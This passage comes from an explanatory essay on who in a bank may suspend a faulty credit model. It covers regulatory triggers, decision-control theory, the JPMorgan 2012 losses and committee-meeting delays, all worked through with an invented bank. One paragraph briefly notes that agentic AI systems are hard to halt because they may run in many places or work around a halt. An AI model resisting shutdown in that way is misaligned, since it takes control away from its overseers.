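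The agencies also changed how they describe the harm. In 2011, they defined model risk as the chance that relying on a wrong or misused model would have "adverse consequences", and their examples were financial loss, poor decisions and harm to the bank's reputation. In 2026, they changed the phrase to "adverse financial consequences". If each of the eight wrongly refused loans would have earned the invented bank $500, the bank loses $4,000 a day, or about $1 million over a year of 250 working days. Few managers at a bank with more than $30 billion in assets would stop a major model over $1 million, but they might well decide differently if they counted the 2,000 people wrongly refused a loan. Wrong refusals can also break discrimination or consumer protection laws, which supervisors can still enforce, but proving a violation usually takes far longer than stopping a model.

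In Britain the trigger is a "significant" breach, and each bank decides what that means. A PSI of 0.32 is well above the hypothetical bank's red limit, so most people would probably call it significant. A defender of the model could reply that the PSI measures the mix of applicants and isn't evidence of poor performance. The PRA's wording doesn't settle this. A bank can avoid the dispute by writing down which measures count, as the UAE also asks in its discussion of triggers set in advance.

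The trigger for EU deployers to suspend a system is reason to consider that using it as instructed may create a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. This trigger does not depend on a bank's own limits. The deployer needs little evidence and no proof, but the type of harm must meet a demanding standard.

At the invented bank, this would give the analyst's two figures very different legal weight. The PSI of 0.32 shows only that the scores have shifted, which is little evidence of a risk to anyone's rights. The approval ratio of 0.72 between older and younger applicants matters more, because EU law protects people from age discrimination. The ratio doesn't prove discrimination, but it would be hard for the bank to claim that it had no reason to consider the possibility. If the broken income field affected people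 of every age and background equally, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the eight wrong refusals put those applicants' rights at risk.

A model can also fail a bank supervisor's test without coming close to failing the EU's. If the credit model began approving people who couldn't repay, defaults would rise, the bank would lose money, and any supervisor would want to know why. The approved borrowers might suffer too, but much later and less obviously than people refused a loan. A bank subject to both kinds of rule therefore needs two kinds of trigger, one for the model's performance and one for harm to the people it scores.

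### How fast

None of these regulators gives a deadline in hours or days for stopping a model. In 2011 the American agencies expected senior managers to take "prompt remedial action when necessary", and wanted someone with enough influence to ensure problems were dealt with in a timely way. In the UAE and Britain, "promptly" applies to discussing or reporting a problem, not to suspending or restricting the model.

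EU lawmakers used the strongest words. Providers must take corrective action "immediately". Deployers must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay", and must suspend the system. Read strictly, "without undue delay" applies only to informing, so the suspension has no stated time limit. But it would be strange for a bank to tell the authorities at once that its model may be dangerous and then keep using it for a month.

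A policy could define "prompt" as two working days or ten, and either would look reasonable. At the invented bank, the bank would wrongly refuse 16 more people before acting under the first definition, and 80 under the second.

Some vagueness about how soon a bank must suspend a model is defensible. The bank needs a few days to check about 75 refused files, which would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one of the wrong refusals. If it had to suspend the model within 24 hours, it would have to decide before anyone had checked, and if the refusals simply reflected a downturn, the suspension would only lengthen waits. This justifies a delay only if someone has started the check, but regulators don't distinguish in their wording between a bank that is checking files and one that is waiting for a meeting. Supervisors have been stricter where losses build up in seconds, as in automated trading,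 where firms must be able to cancel all their orders at once.

### Whether anyone has to comply

The American guidance became less binding in 2026, when the agencies promised not to criticize departures from it, but the change was smaller than that promise suggests. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy's comparison of the two versions, describes the new one as an "explicit non-enforceable, risk-based framework". The 2011 version was also guidance, and its sentence about control staff restricting models used the word "should". In 2021 the agencies adopted rules under which examiners do not criticize a bank merely for departing from guidance, so examiners already could not formally enforce that sentence for its last five years. The first footnote of the 2026 text cites those rules.

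That footnote also contains the exception for illegal or unsafe practices. A bank that knew its model was badly wrong but kept using it for a year because nobody had permission to stop it might well fall under this exception. But an examiner would normally raise this in a review after the damage, and the exception doesn't settle whether a control officer should act at the time.

Along with the 2011 text, the OCC withdrew the model risk booklet of its examiners' handbook and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about model risk management, including banks' use of AI. That would be a good opportunity to ask whether they should restore the authority to restrict a model.

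The PRA's principles are expectations rather than rules, so a British bank can depart from them if it can justify its alternative. They still carry more weight than the American text because the senior manager is accountable for the whole framework and so has a personal reason to know who may stop a model, even though the PRA doesn't directly ask banks to say who that is.

The UAE's central bank writes "must" in many places where the American and British supervisors write "should". The obligation covers the process, including reporting, discussion and escalation, but suspension remains optional. A committee would comply if it promptly discussed a failing model and minuted its decision to leave the model running.

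Canada and Singapore are still phasing in their rules. Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, will call for the contingency plans and escalation procedures that Torys described. A contingency plan helps an organisation stop a model, because an organisation without a replacement will find reasons to keep using the model. But a plan for what happens after a stop doesn't establish who may order one, and an escalation procedure does so only if it ends with someone who has that power.

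Singapore's central bank issued its guidelines on AI risk on October 7, 2026, after a consultation that opened in November 2025. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, a much wider scope than the American guidance has. The regulator expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks "with clear accountabilities" and to answer for the risks of AI from outside suppliers. Respondents to the consultation strongly supported a principles-based approach proportionate to risk. Such an approach usually leaves a firm to choose its own decision-makers.

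According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a timeline of the rules, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect on October 7, 2027. Those on controls over the life cycle of an AI system follow a year later. A Singaporean bank could therefore have to say who is accountable for its AI a year before it has to put in place all the controls that person would need. A careful bank would do both at once, so that no executive is accountable for a model without a working means of restricting it.

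Of these texts, only the AI Act is law in the ordinary sense. A deployer that fails in its duties under Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to providers that fail to take corrective action.

Banks have a partial exception, but its extent is uncertain. Under Article 26(5), a financial institution meets its "monitoring obligation" if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The duty to suspend appears in the same paragraph as the duty to monitor, so a bank could argue that following those rules satisfies both. The more natural reading is that the exception covers only monitoring, and that a bank with reason to think its model endangers people's rights must still suspend it.

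The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties in high-risk uses such as credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked to postpone the date for these uses to December 2027 at the latest. Organisations planning around the duty to suspend need to check the final date.

### Stopping requirements in AI rules more widely

Like bank supervisors, many other regulators leave open who may suspend a model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully sets out how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The invented bank would need to preserve the record of what each applicant typed and what the model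 received, because nobody could find the eight people a day who deserved a loan without it.

The figure of seven in forty is a rough guide. It depends on which instruments are included, and one binding EU-wide law matters more than a dozen voluntary codes. The survey also covers AI rules rather than banking guidance, and it leaves out the UAE, Canada and Singapore. It is mainly useful here for showing that an organisation outside banking, such as a hospital or a benefits agency, can't assume that an AI law settles who may stop its model.

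Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that talk of a "kill switch" hides the difficulty. A switch is a piece of equipment, while stopping is something that an institution does, and lawmakers have to decide four things about it:

- what people can technically interrupt;
- who may interrupt it;
- what evidence justifies doing so;
- whose knowledge counts.

The last of these is missing from most discussions of model risk. A loan officer at the hypothetical bank might notice that applicants with good salaries were listed with low incomes, weeks before the next quarterly test. Whether that observation could stop the model would depend on whether the bank treated it as evidence or as a complaint.

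Perez focuses mainly on agentic AI, which is technically hard to halt because a system may run in many places at once or work around the attempt. A credit model on the bank's own server is much simpler to halt. An engineer can disconnect it in minutes, so the obstacle is nearly always a lack of permission.

In the United States, Perez finds no federal law that assigns the power to halt an AI system. State AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but don't give anyone the power to interrupt a system. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress in July 2026. South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of certain automated information services.

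In June 2026, three days after the AI company Anthropic released one of its most capable models to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals from that model and a closely related one. The government had no law written for stopping such a system, so the department relied on export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access didn't return until July 1. The invented bank would have the same problem if its control function barred the model from one product but its software could only turn the model on or off for all of them.

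Anthropic disputed the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe systems. It wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". If a bank's control function restricted the credit model, the head of consumer lending would probably want much the same from the bank's policy.

Letting as many people as possible suspend a model would not solve the problem either. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, and the law requires signs that point it out. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell on an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. One accident can't show how often people fail to act, and most emergencies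 are easier to recognise than a shift in credit scores. People can also stop an escalator without good reason, and the sudden stop can throw riders off balance and injure them. If every loan officer could suspend the invented bank's model, one officer's mistake would send all 400 of the day's applicants to the fallback.

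## Why reporting and stopping are given to different people

Suppose the invented bank divides these roles in a fairly ordinary way. The head of consumer lending is responsible for reporting a breach, the validators judge whether the credit model is sound, and only the model risk committee may suspend it. Each has part of what a good decision needs, and none can make one alone. Bankers give four arguments for this arrangement, each of which justifies something narrower than a ban on anyone acting before the committee does.

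### The usual reasons

Validators are supposed to have no stake in whether a model passes. The PRA suggests protecting their impartiality with separate reporting lines and incentives, or by having an independent party review the test results. One argument against letting validators switch models off is that they would lose this impartiality. A validator who suspended a credit model would have a reputation at risk when a committee later asked whether the model had been faulty. That is a good reason for someone else to review the suspension afterwards, but not for making the validator ask permission first, because before the suspension the validator has less to gain or lose from whether the model is found faulty than almost anyone else in the bank.

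The owner knows what stopping the model would disrupt. The head of consumer lending may have promised car dealers an answer within the hour, or may know that half the loan officers who would take over from the model are away on a course. A validator probably knows neither. But knowing the effects of a stop is little help in judging whether the model is wrong. Much of this knowledge changes slowly, so the owner could write most of it down before anything goes wrong.

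A stop also creates work for several departments. Engineers have to reroute applications, managers have to find staff to read them, and lawyers have to check that refusal letters still give the right reasons. If a validator suspended the model without telling anyone, 400 applications a day could pile up undecided. A committee can coordinate the departments. Leaving a faulty model on also creates work, because the complaints team and the lawyers will eventually have to deal with the people it wrongly refused. But they are not at the meeting where the bank decides to wait, and the work may not reach them for months.

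Finally, senior managers carry personal liability. The PRA expects a bank to record responsibility for its model risk framework in a named executive's statement of responsibilities. British regulators can fine or ban an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules in their area. That executive could fairly object if a junior validator shut down a major product, but would have at least as much reason to object if the validator had seen the fault and had to let it continue for six weeks. Liability justifies telling the executive about a breach quickly and letting them overrule whoever acted on it, but it doesn't require others to wait for the executive before acting.

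### Managing a decision and controlling it

Economists have a more general explanation for dividing power inside organisations. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked why so many organisations survive even though the people who make the decisions don't bear most of the financial results. At a large company the shareholders bear them, because they get whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else. Managers could therefore be careless with other people's money, or help themselves to it. Fama and Jensen's answer is that these organisations split up each decision, which they divide into four steps:

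- initiation, or proposing what to do;
- ratification, or choosing which proposals go ahead;
- implementation, or carrying them out;
- monitoring, or measuring how well the people responsible performed and rewarding them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and these usually go to the same people. They call ratification and monitoring "decision control". Separating the two means that no individual has exclusive management and control of the same decision. Auditors apply this idea when they recommend that an employee who sends out bills should not also record customers' payments.

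At the invented bank, the head of consumer lending proposed the credit model and runs it, which is management. Ratifying the model and monitoring it are both control, so this theory is weak support for keeping reporting and stopping apart. Fama and Jensen give no reason to withhold the power to stop a model from the people who monitor it, as long as those people are independent of the business. Their argument is stronger against letting owners monitor their own models, which Deloitte found at 30% of the banks it surveyed.

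A defender of the committee can apply the theory differently. Suspending a model is itself a decision with downsides, and a validator who proposed a suspension, ordered it, and then judged whether it had been wise would control all four steps of that decision. Someone else should therefore ratify or review the stop. That seems right, but Fama and Jensen don't discuss whether this check must come before the model is switched off. If the model is already causing harm, each day spent waiting for approval adds about eight wrong refusals.

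Separation has drawbacks, and Fama and Jensen don't expect to find it everywhere. In a small, simple organisation, one or a few people hold most of the detailed knowledge that would be hard to pass on, so it is efficient for them to both manage and control decisions. The usual safeguard is that they also own the business. A lender with one owner and one model has little use for a committee. Law and accounting firms are a mixed case. Small teams make most decisions about their own clients, but the partners share liability for each other's mistakes, which gives them a reason to monitor each other. A large bank can't easily copy this, because its head of lending would bear only a tiny part of the loss from a bad model.

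The theory is also about protecting the people who bear the financial results, and refused applicants are not among them. Control staff could serve shareholders perfectly and still ignore eight wrong refusals a day until the harm affected profits. Fama and Jensen limit their analysis to private organisations that depend on voluntary contracts, so it doesn't cover a benefits agency. Their evidence is also indirect. They look at which arrangements are common among companies, partnerships, mutual funds and charities, and infer that these survive because they work.

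### Formal and real authority

A committee may have the right to stop a model without effectively controlling the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on information. A superior who knows little about a proposal can overrule it, but she risks choosing something worse. If her interests are close enough to her subordinate's, she does better by approving what he recommends.

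In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If she finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only he does, she rubber-stamps his recommendation. In the simplest version, the two of them prefer the same project with probability α, and the chance that the superior gets the outcome she wants is:

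$$E + (1 - E) \times e \times \alpha$$

Suppose the committee has properly informed itself about one model in five, the head of consumer lending knows the facts nine times in ten, and the two want the same thing three-quarters of the time. The committee then decides from its own knowledge in 20% of cases and approves the head's recommendation in 72%. It gets what it wants in 74% of cases, but the head effectively makes more than three times as many decisions as the committee, which has the formal power to make them.

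In the remaining 8% of cases, neither side knows enough, so nothing happens. Aghion and Tirole treat inaction as harmless because it only means that nobody starts a new project. But if a decision model is already in use, inaction leaves it running, so their analysis probably understates the harm caused by ignorance here.

A subordinate gains still more real authority when the superior is overloaded. A committee responsible for 365 models, for example, can't study each of them. The same happens when several superiors must all agree before they intervene. Urgency also has this effect, because a superior with less time to investigate is more likely to approve whatever is in front of her. A committee that hears of a serious breach may therefore follow the business's advice because the matter is urgent, which is nearly the opposite of what the bank wanted the committee to do.

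The obvious remedy, a better-informed and more assertive committee, would lead the head of lending to put less effort into understanding the model. The subordinate's reward for learning about a project is proportional to 1 − *E*, the chance that the superior won't know enough to overrule him. If the committee raised *E* from 0.2 to 0.6, it would halve that reward.

The head of lending might also say less. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who already knows something that would help his superior investigate. He shares it only if the fraction of his private benefit he expects to keep when she gets her way is greater than *e*, his own chance of being informed. A head of lending who is informed nine times in ten and expects to keep three-quarters of the benefit would therefore stay quiet. He would speak up if his interests were close enough to his superior's, and being subordinate could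 even make him more willing to do so.

Giving outsiders the power to stop a decision model has a real drawback, because subordinates may tell them less, though a bank can limit this. In the theoretical model, nobody can force a subordinate to share information. A bank can require an analyst to send the population stability index (PSI) to the validators whatever the head of lending thinks of it, but it can't require people to share half-formed worries, such as a loan officer's remark that incomes have looked odd since Tuesday.

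Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, an arrangement very like that of a deployed model. The subordinate starts an activity without prior approval, and the superior may later evaluate it and shut it down. Since shutting it down causes losses of its own, she does so only if letting it continue would cause larger ones. She therefore knowingly leaves some small faults alone, which is the right choice if she has counted the relevant losses.

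### How sure each person needs to be

Nobody at the invented bank knows on the day of the breach whether the model is faulty. Let *p* be the probability that it is. Stopping a faulty model brings a daily gain *H*, and stopping a sound one has a daily cost *C*. The expected gain from a stop is *pH* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, so stopping pays when:

$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

Suppose that moving 400 applicants a day to the fallback costs $25 each in overtime and delay, or $10,000 a day, whether or not the model is faulty, and that a faulty model does $50,000 of harm a day, mostly to the people it wrongly refuses. Stopping a faulty model therefore saves $40,000 a day after the cost of the fallback. With *C* at $10,000 and *H* at $40,000, the bank should stop the model if the chance of a fault is above 20%, even though the model is probably fine at that level.

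The people who might make the decision feel different parts of these sums:

| Who decides | Gain they feel | Cost they feel | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who feels everything | $40,000 | $10,000 | 20% |
| Owner who feels a tenth of the gain | $4,000 | $10,000 | 71% |
| Validator who feels a tenth of the cost | $40,000 | $1,000 | 2% |
| Validator who feels none of the cost | $40,000 | $0 | 0% |
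| Owner who feels a tenth of both | $4,000 | $1,000 | 20% |

An owner who feels a tenth of the gain waits until a fault is much more likely than not. The 71% may be too low, because it assumes that he takes a tenth of the net gain. If he bears the whole $10,000 cost of the fallback every day but only a tenth of the $50,000 harm, he would be paying $10,000 to avoid $5,000, and he wouldn't stop the model even if he were certain it was faulty.

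A validator who bears none of the cost of stopping the model stops it at almost any suspicion. For a single decision, this is often a smaller mistake than leaving the model on when a fault is likely. An owner who leaves it on at a 50% chance of a fault loses an expected $15,000 a day, while a validator who turns it off at a 5% chance loses $7,500 a day. But weak suspicions are usually more common than strong ones. With these figures, if there are more than two 5% alarms for every 50% alarm, the validator does more damage over a year than the owner. A bank with hundreds of models and frequent false breaches could easily be in that position.

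In practice, validators usually have something to lose by stopping a model. They have to work with the people whose models they stop, and if the head of lending has a say in their promotion, they may have more to lose than he does. But they may also get the blame for a fault they missed and no credit for leaving a sound model running, which gives them a reason to stop models.

The last row of the table suggests a remedy other than giving someone else the power to stop the model. An owner who feels only a tenth of each sum still has the right cut-off, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two sums. If the bank charged wrong refusals to the lending division's results as strictly as it charges overtime, the owner would have much less reason to wait. This is harder to do because wrong refusals, unlike overtime, do not appear in the accounts every month, so somebody has to look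 for them.

Better evidence also narrows the disagreement. Suppose everyone starts by giving a fault a 50% chance, and the analyst checks refused files for incomes that don't match what the applicant typed. A fault should produce a mismatch in 4% of files. After 25 clean files, the chance of a fault falls to about 26%, still above the 20% cut-off. After 75, it is about 4% and the model should stay on, although the validator who loses nothing by stopping it would still want it off. A single mismatch would raise the chance close to 100%, and nearly everyone would agree to stop. Who has the power to stop the model therefore matters most in the first few days, before anyone has checked the files, and it also matters who can order the check.

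### Whether the power belongs outside the business

*The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, an MIT Sloan Management Review essay by Adobe's head of AI and data governance, argues for taking the power to stop a model away from the business side. According to the essay, AI ethics officers and responsible AI teams at most companies can flag a problem, recommend a remedy or escalate, but can't stop anything. The decision to stop a model usually belongs to someone whose main job is to ship products and hit revenue targets. The essay adds that companies have bought registries and dashboards that let them see problems, and have mistaken these tools for the ability to act.

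The remedy is a governance team with explicit authority to stop a deployment, a direct line to senior leaders, and independence from the product teams. Companies should be able to say who may stop a model, whether that person knows it is their job, and whether they have the standing to do it when it conflicts with someone else's plans. The essay adds job security, because a validator who has full authority to stop a model but fears being made redundant is not very independent. Fama and Jensen made a similar point about boards. They expected that only the board could effectively dismiss the top managers who inform it, so that those managers could speak about one another without fear of reprisal.

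The cut-off formula supports the Adobe argument. Someone who answers for revenue immediately sees the cost of a stop but sees little or none of the harm to outsiders. However, the essay is weak evidence about companies in general. It cites no survey to support its claim that most people can't say who would shut down a harmful model, and it was written by a head of governance, who has an obvious interest in governance teams having more power.

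Adobe's own arrangement is also less decisive than what the essay demands. Every AI system there has a named owner, and a central steering committee with "escalation authority" reports independently of the product team, to the trust and security organisation. But a committee that can only escalate would fail the essay's own test, and the essay doesn't specify whether this one can switch a system off over the owner's objection, or whether anyone can do so before it meets.

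There is a serious case for leaving the decision with the business. The owner bears the cost of a stop, so he won't order one over every amber warning. He also knows the customers and can often choose a milder response, such as sending only the lowest band to loan officers. The Aghion and Tirole model predicts that if outsiders can overrule him at will, he will learn less about the decision model and, when his interests differ enough from theirs, tell them less. He may also feel less responsible for the results, and it is hard to hold him accountable for a product that another department can turn off.

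Who should have the power to stop a model depends largely on who its mistakes hurt. Bad loans show up in the lending division's own results, so the head of lending has a strong reason to act on them, but wrong refusals hardly show up there. Aghion and Tirole likewise expect a company to keep decisions at the centre when a division's choices have large effects on others, and to delegate those that mostly affect the division itself. They had effects inside the company in mind, but the reasoning is stronger for applicants, who have no department to speak for them. For models whose mistakes fall mainly on outsiders, the Adobe argument seems right to me about who should hold that power, though the business should still supply the facts about what a stop would cost.

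### JPMorgan's losses in 2012

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on one portfolio in 2012, even though it had risk limits, regular reports of breaches and a group that reviewed its models. The loss came from its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Traders there held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies seem to default. In the first three months of the year, they increased the portfolio from about $51 billion to $157 billion.

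A task force of JPMorgan's own managers published its review in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations followed with a longer report in March. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, noted that the task force described its views of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as consistent with the conclusions "he himself has reached". Managers are badly placed to judge the person they work for, and independent validators are supposed to solve the same problem. The review did give Dimon some of the responsibility, and the bank halved his pay for 2012, but the senators' account still deserves more weight on who could have intervened.

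The subcommittee counted more than 330 recorded breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory levels from January through April, or about four every working day. They covered all five measures the office used. Yet JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), an interim review from that July, called the office's judgement, execution and escalation in the first quarter poor. Both findings can be true because breach notices that arrive four times a day soon become routine, and many people in the office thought the limits were wrong rather than the trades.

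In January the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their limits on value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one day in twenty. Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million. At the end of the month the office adopted a new model, and its measured risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although the traders hadn't reduced the portfolio. They later enlarged it.

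An employee of the Chief Investment Office had developed the new model, which ran partly on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. The task force found that one calculation divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the change of 2 should have been divided by 5, giving 40%, but the spreadsheet divided it by 10, giving 20%. This error made prices look about half as volatile as they were, though the task force couldn't establish how much of the fall in measured risk it caused. The bank went back to the old model in May and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

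JPMorgan's separate model reviewers had approved the new model. The task force found that the office had pressed them to hurry, and that they may have been more willing to overlook the model's flaws as a result. Their formal independence didn't protect them from pressure by a business that badly wanted a lower risk figure.

Ina Drew, who ran the Chief Investment Office, could have ordered a reduction at any time. Dimon could have overruled her, and he and Hogan could have refused to raise the bank-wide limit. Both men were outside the business and had formal authority over it, but they relied on information that came largely from the office, including the news that a better model was on its way. This is a clear example of Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority.

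Risk staff closer to the trades did no better. Around the start of March, another of the bank's measures indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year, and a senior risk officer in the office dismissed the figures as "garbage". That estimate was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, but the warning was sound. Some finance staff, meanwhile, thought it was the risk organisation's job to raise problems in the portfolio.

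Drew, the head of the business, ordered the traders to stop on March 23, more than two months after the January breaches and before the first newspaper stories about their positions. This complicates the Adobe argument, because her order came far too late but the independent executives, who also had the power to stop the trading, didn't use it. Independence would have helped only if those executives had also had their own information and the confidence to act on it.

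A bank can't switch off a portfolio the way it can switch off a credit model. JPMorgan still owned the derivatives after Drew's order, and most of the $6.2 billion loss came later, as they kept losing value. If the invented bank suspended its credit model, the model's wrong refusals would end that day, though the fallback might make some of its own.

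## How committee calendars delay a stop

At the invented bank, only the model risk committee may suspend the credit model, and it meets four times a year. Until it acts, the bank will keep refusing loans to about eight people a day who deserve them. Much of the delay is the wait for the next meeting. The rest is the time it takes someone to notice the fault and write a report before the meeting, and engineers to carry out the decision afterwards.

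### Five parts of the delay

The time from the first wrong refusal to the halt has five parts:

- detection, from the start of the harm to the test that reveals a breach;
- report writing, from that test to a finished report;
- waiting, from the finished report to the meeting that considers it;
- deliberation, from that meeting to a decision;
- execution, from the decision until the model stops deciding cases.

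The committee's calendar mainly affects the wait. Suppose meetings are *T* days apart and the secretary stops accepting papers *L* days before each one. If the analyst finishes a report at a random time, the next deadline is on average *T*/2 days away, and the meeting follows *L* days after that:

$$\text{average wait} = L + \frac{T}{2} \qquad \text{longest wait} = L + T$$

For example, a committee might meet on March 20 and again 91 days later, on June 19, with papers due 10 days before each meeting. A report finished on March 10 would reach the committee in 10 days, while one finished a day later would take 100. If the committee deferred the item to its next meeting, the delay would grow by the full interval between meetings.

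Suppose the bank tests its model every 30 days, so a fault that starts at a random time runs for 15 days on average before a test. The report takes 10 days. If the committee meets quarterly and papers are due 10 days ahead, the average wait for a meeting is 10 + 45.5 = 55.5 days. The committee decides on the day it meets, and engineers need 5 more days to move applications to the fallback. The average time from the start of the fault to the stop is therefore 85.5 days.

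Meetings and deadlines run on calendar days, so suppose also that the bank takes applications online every day of the week. At eight a day, it wrongly refuses 684 people before the model stops. (A bank that scored applicants only on weekdays, as in the earlier examples, would have about 30% fewer.) Other arrangements would change the total as follows:

| Arrangement | Average wait for a decision | Total days | Wrong refusals |
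|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly meetings | 55.5 | 85.5 | 684 |
| Quarterly meetings, 30% chance of one deferral | 82.8 | 112.8 | 902 |
| Quarterly meetings, weekly tests | 55.5 | 74 | 592 |
| Monthly meetings | 25 | 55 | 440 |
| Decision within 2 days of the report | 2 | 32 | 256 |
| Decision within 2 days, weekly tests | 2 | 20.5 | 164 |

Weekly testing alone spares 92 people, while a decision within two days spares 428. But once the bank decides that fast, detection and report writing take up 25 of the remaining 32 days, so better testing is the obvious next step.

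### Which assumptions matter

The 684 wrong refusals are an average, and the number can vary widely even when the same staff work equally hard. If the fault starts just before a test and the report just makes the deadline, the model stops after 25 days, and the bank wrongly refuses 200 people. If the fault starts just after a test and the report just misses the deadline, the model stops after 146 days, and the bank wrongly refuses 1,168 people.

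The 15-day detection figure assumes that each test covers only the most recent applications. If the analyst pools the whole month, the bank's population stability index turns red only if the fault has lasted for about nine-tenths of the month. Most faults would therefore not turn the index red until the second test after they began. The average time to detection would rise from 15 days to about 42, adding more than 200 wrong refusals.

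Reports don't arrive at random times either. If monthly tests always run on the last day of the month and reports always take 10 days, each report is ready on about the 10th. If the deadline for committee papers is the 9th, the latest report always misses the meeting and the average wait is 69 days, compared with 41 days if the deadline is the 11th. Moving the meeting and its deadline two days later would therefore spare more than 200 people with almost no disruption, though this applies only to faults found by the monthly test.

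The 30% chance of deferral in the table applies to one deferral only. If the committee has a 30% chance of deferring the item every time it comes up, the expected delay rises to 124.5 days, and about 1,000 people are wrongly refused.

### How often committees meet

Quarterly meetings are a common minimum. The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE), for example, requires each bank's model oversight committee to meet at least once a quarter. The committee must be separate from the bank's other risk committees and cover all the bank's models.

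Elsewhere the published rules mostly concern the board's risk committee, which oversees many risks besides models. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the board risk committee of a large bank holding company (a company that owns banks) must meet at least quarterly, "or more frequently as needed". The eCFR, the code's online edition, sets the same minimum for large companies that own savings and loan associations. *Risk Committee*, the committee's terms of reference at the British building society HRBS, requires at least four meetings a year. Another bank's charter, *Credit Risk Committee* (2024), schedules each quarterly meeting for the month after the quarter ends. That committee could therefore see figures from the end of March within weeks, but would normally not see figures from the end of April until July.

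Under *Risk Committee TOR Sept 25* (2026), the terms of reference for the board risk committee of Vanquis, a British lender, papers are due five working days before each meeting unless members agree otherwise. That is usually one calendar week. If the invented bank used a one-week deadline instead of 10 days, its total would fall only from 684 to 660, because most of the wait comes from the gap between meetings.

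These are minimums, and committees of managers often meet more frequently than boards do. According to a 2018 inquiry, Commonwealth Bank of Australia had one committee that met weekly to oversee credit risk, another that met monthly to oversee market, liquidity and funding risks, and a third that met quarterly to advise on how risk problems should affect pay. There is little public evidence on how often model risk committees meet. The quarterly committee in the example is realistic, but many banks are probably faster.

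Some banks' board risk committees may not consider models at all. Deloitte's *What's next for bank board risk governance?* (2017) examined the charters of 50 large banks around the world and two American nonbank financial companies. Only about half of the American charters mentioned oversight of model risk. The figure is old, and Deloitte cautions that a committee may do things its charter omits.

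Smaller banks can lose more time before a committee hears of a problem. *Model Risk Framework for Medium-Sized and Small Banks* (2025), from the American industry group ProSight Financial Association, recommends monitoring each model at least once a year, and riskier models more often. If the invented bank tested its credit model only once a year, detection alone would take six months on average, and the total delay would rise to about 253 days, with about 2,000 wrong refusals. A credit model that refuses people automatically should count as risky enough to be tested far more often.

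### Why a meeting may not produce a decision

The formula assumes that the committee meets on its scheduled date and decides that day, but either assumption can fail. A committee needs a quorum, the minimum number of members who must attend for its decisions to count. The *Credit Risk Committee* charter sets the quorum at a simple majority. If a committee has seven members and each has an 80% chance of being free on a given day, at least four will be free about 97% of the time. If the rules also require the chief risk officer to attend, the chance of a quorum falls to 79%. Absences also cluster in August and at the end of December, so the true figures would be lower then.

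Crowded agendas can also delay a stop. Large banks in Deloitte's 2025 survey have 365 models on average, and banks of all sizes validate 39% of their models every year. A committee that reviewed all those annual validations would have about 36 at each quarterly meeting. A three-hour meeting would allow five minutes for each, with no time left for breaches. Six of the banks reported more than 1,000 models, and one had 3,774. Committees at such banks have to delegate most of this work, which gives the staff who sort the papers considerable influence over what the committee sees.

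The Central Bank of the UAE requires the committee to discuss every breach, which guarantees each one a place on the agenda but not enough time to reach a decision.

Requests for more analysis can be the most harmful part of deliberation. Suppose the committee sees the red index and sensibly asks whether a downturn explains it. The analyst needs 20 days to answer, but the committee next meets in 91 days. During the 71 days between the answer and the meeting, the bank wrongly refuses another 568 people. The committee could avoid most of these refusals by holding a short extra meeting to hear the answer. It could also suspend the model until the answer arrives.

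A good report would answer the most likely questions in advance. For the credit model, those include which inputs moved, how many refused applicants' files someone has checked, and what the fallback would cost. ProSight suggests that a bank write down the action for each level of performance, which would also leave the committee less to debate. Its example of a red or amber result is a credit model whose accuracy has dropped from 90% to between 75% and 80%.

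Members may also leave a decision to each other. The head of lending may expect the validators to insist on a stop if the problem is serious, and the validators may expect the chief risk officer to do so. Everyone can then leave the meeting believing someone else is dealing with the problem.

### Late action at two banks

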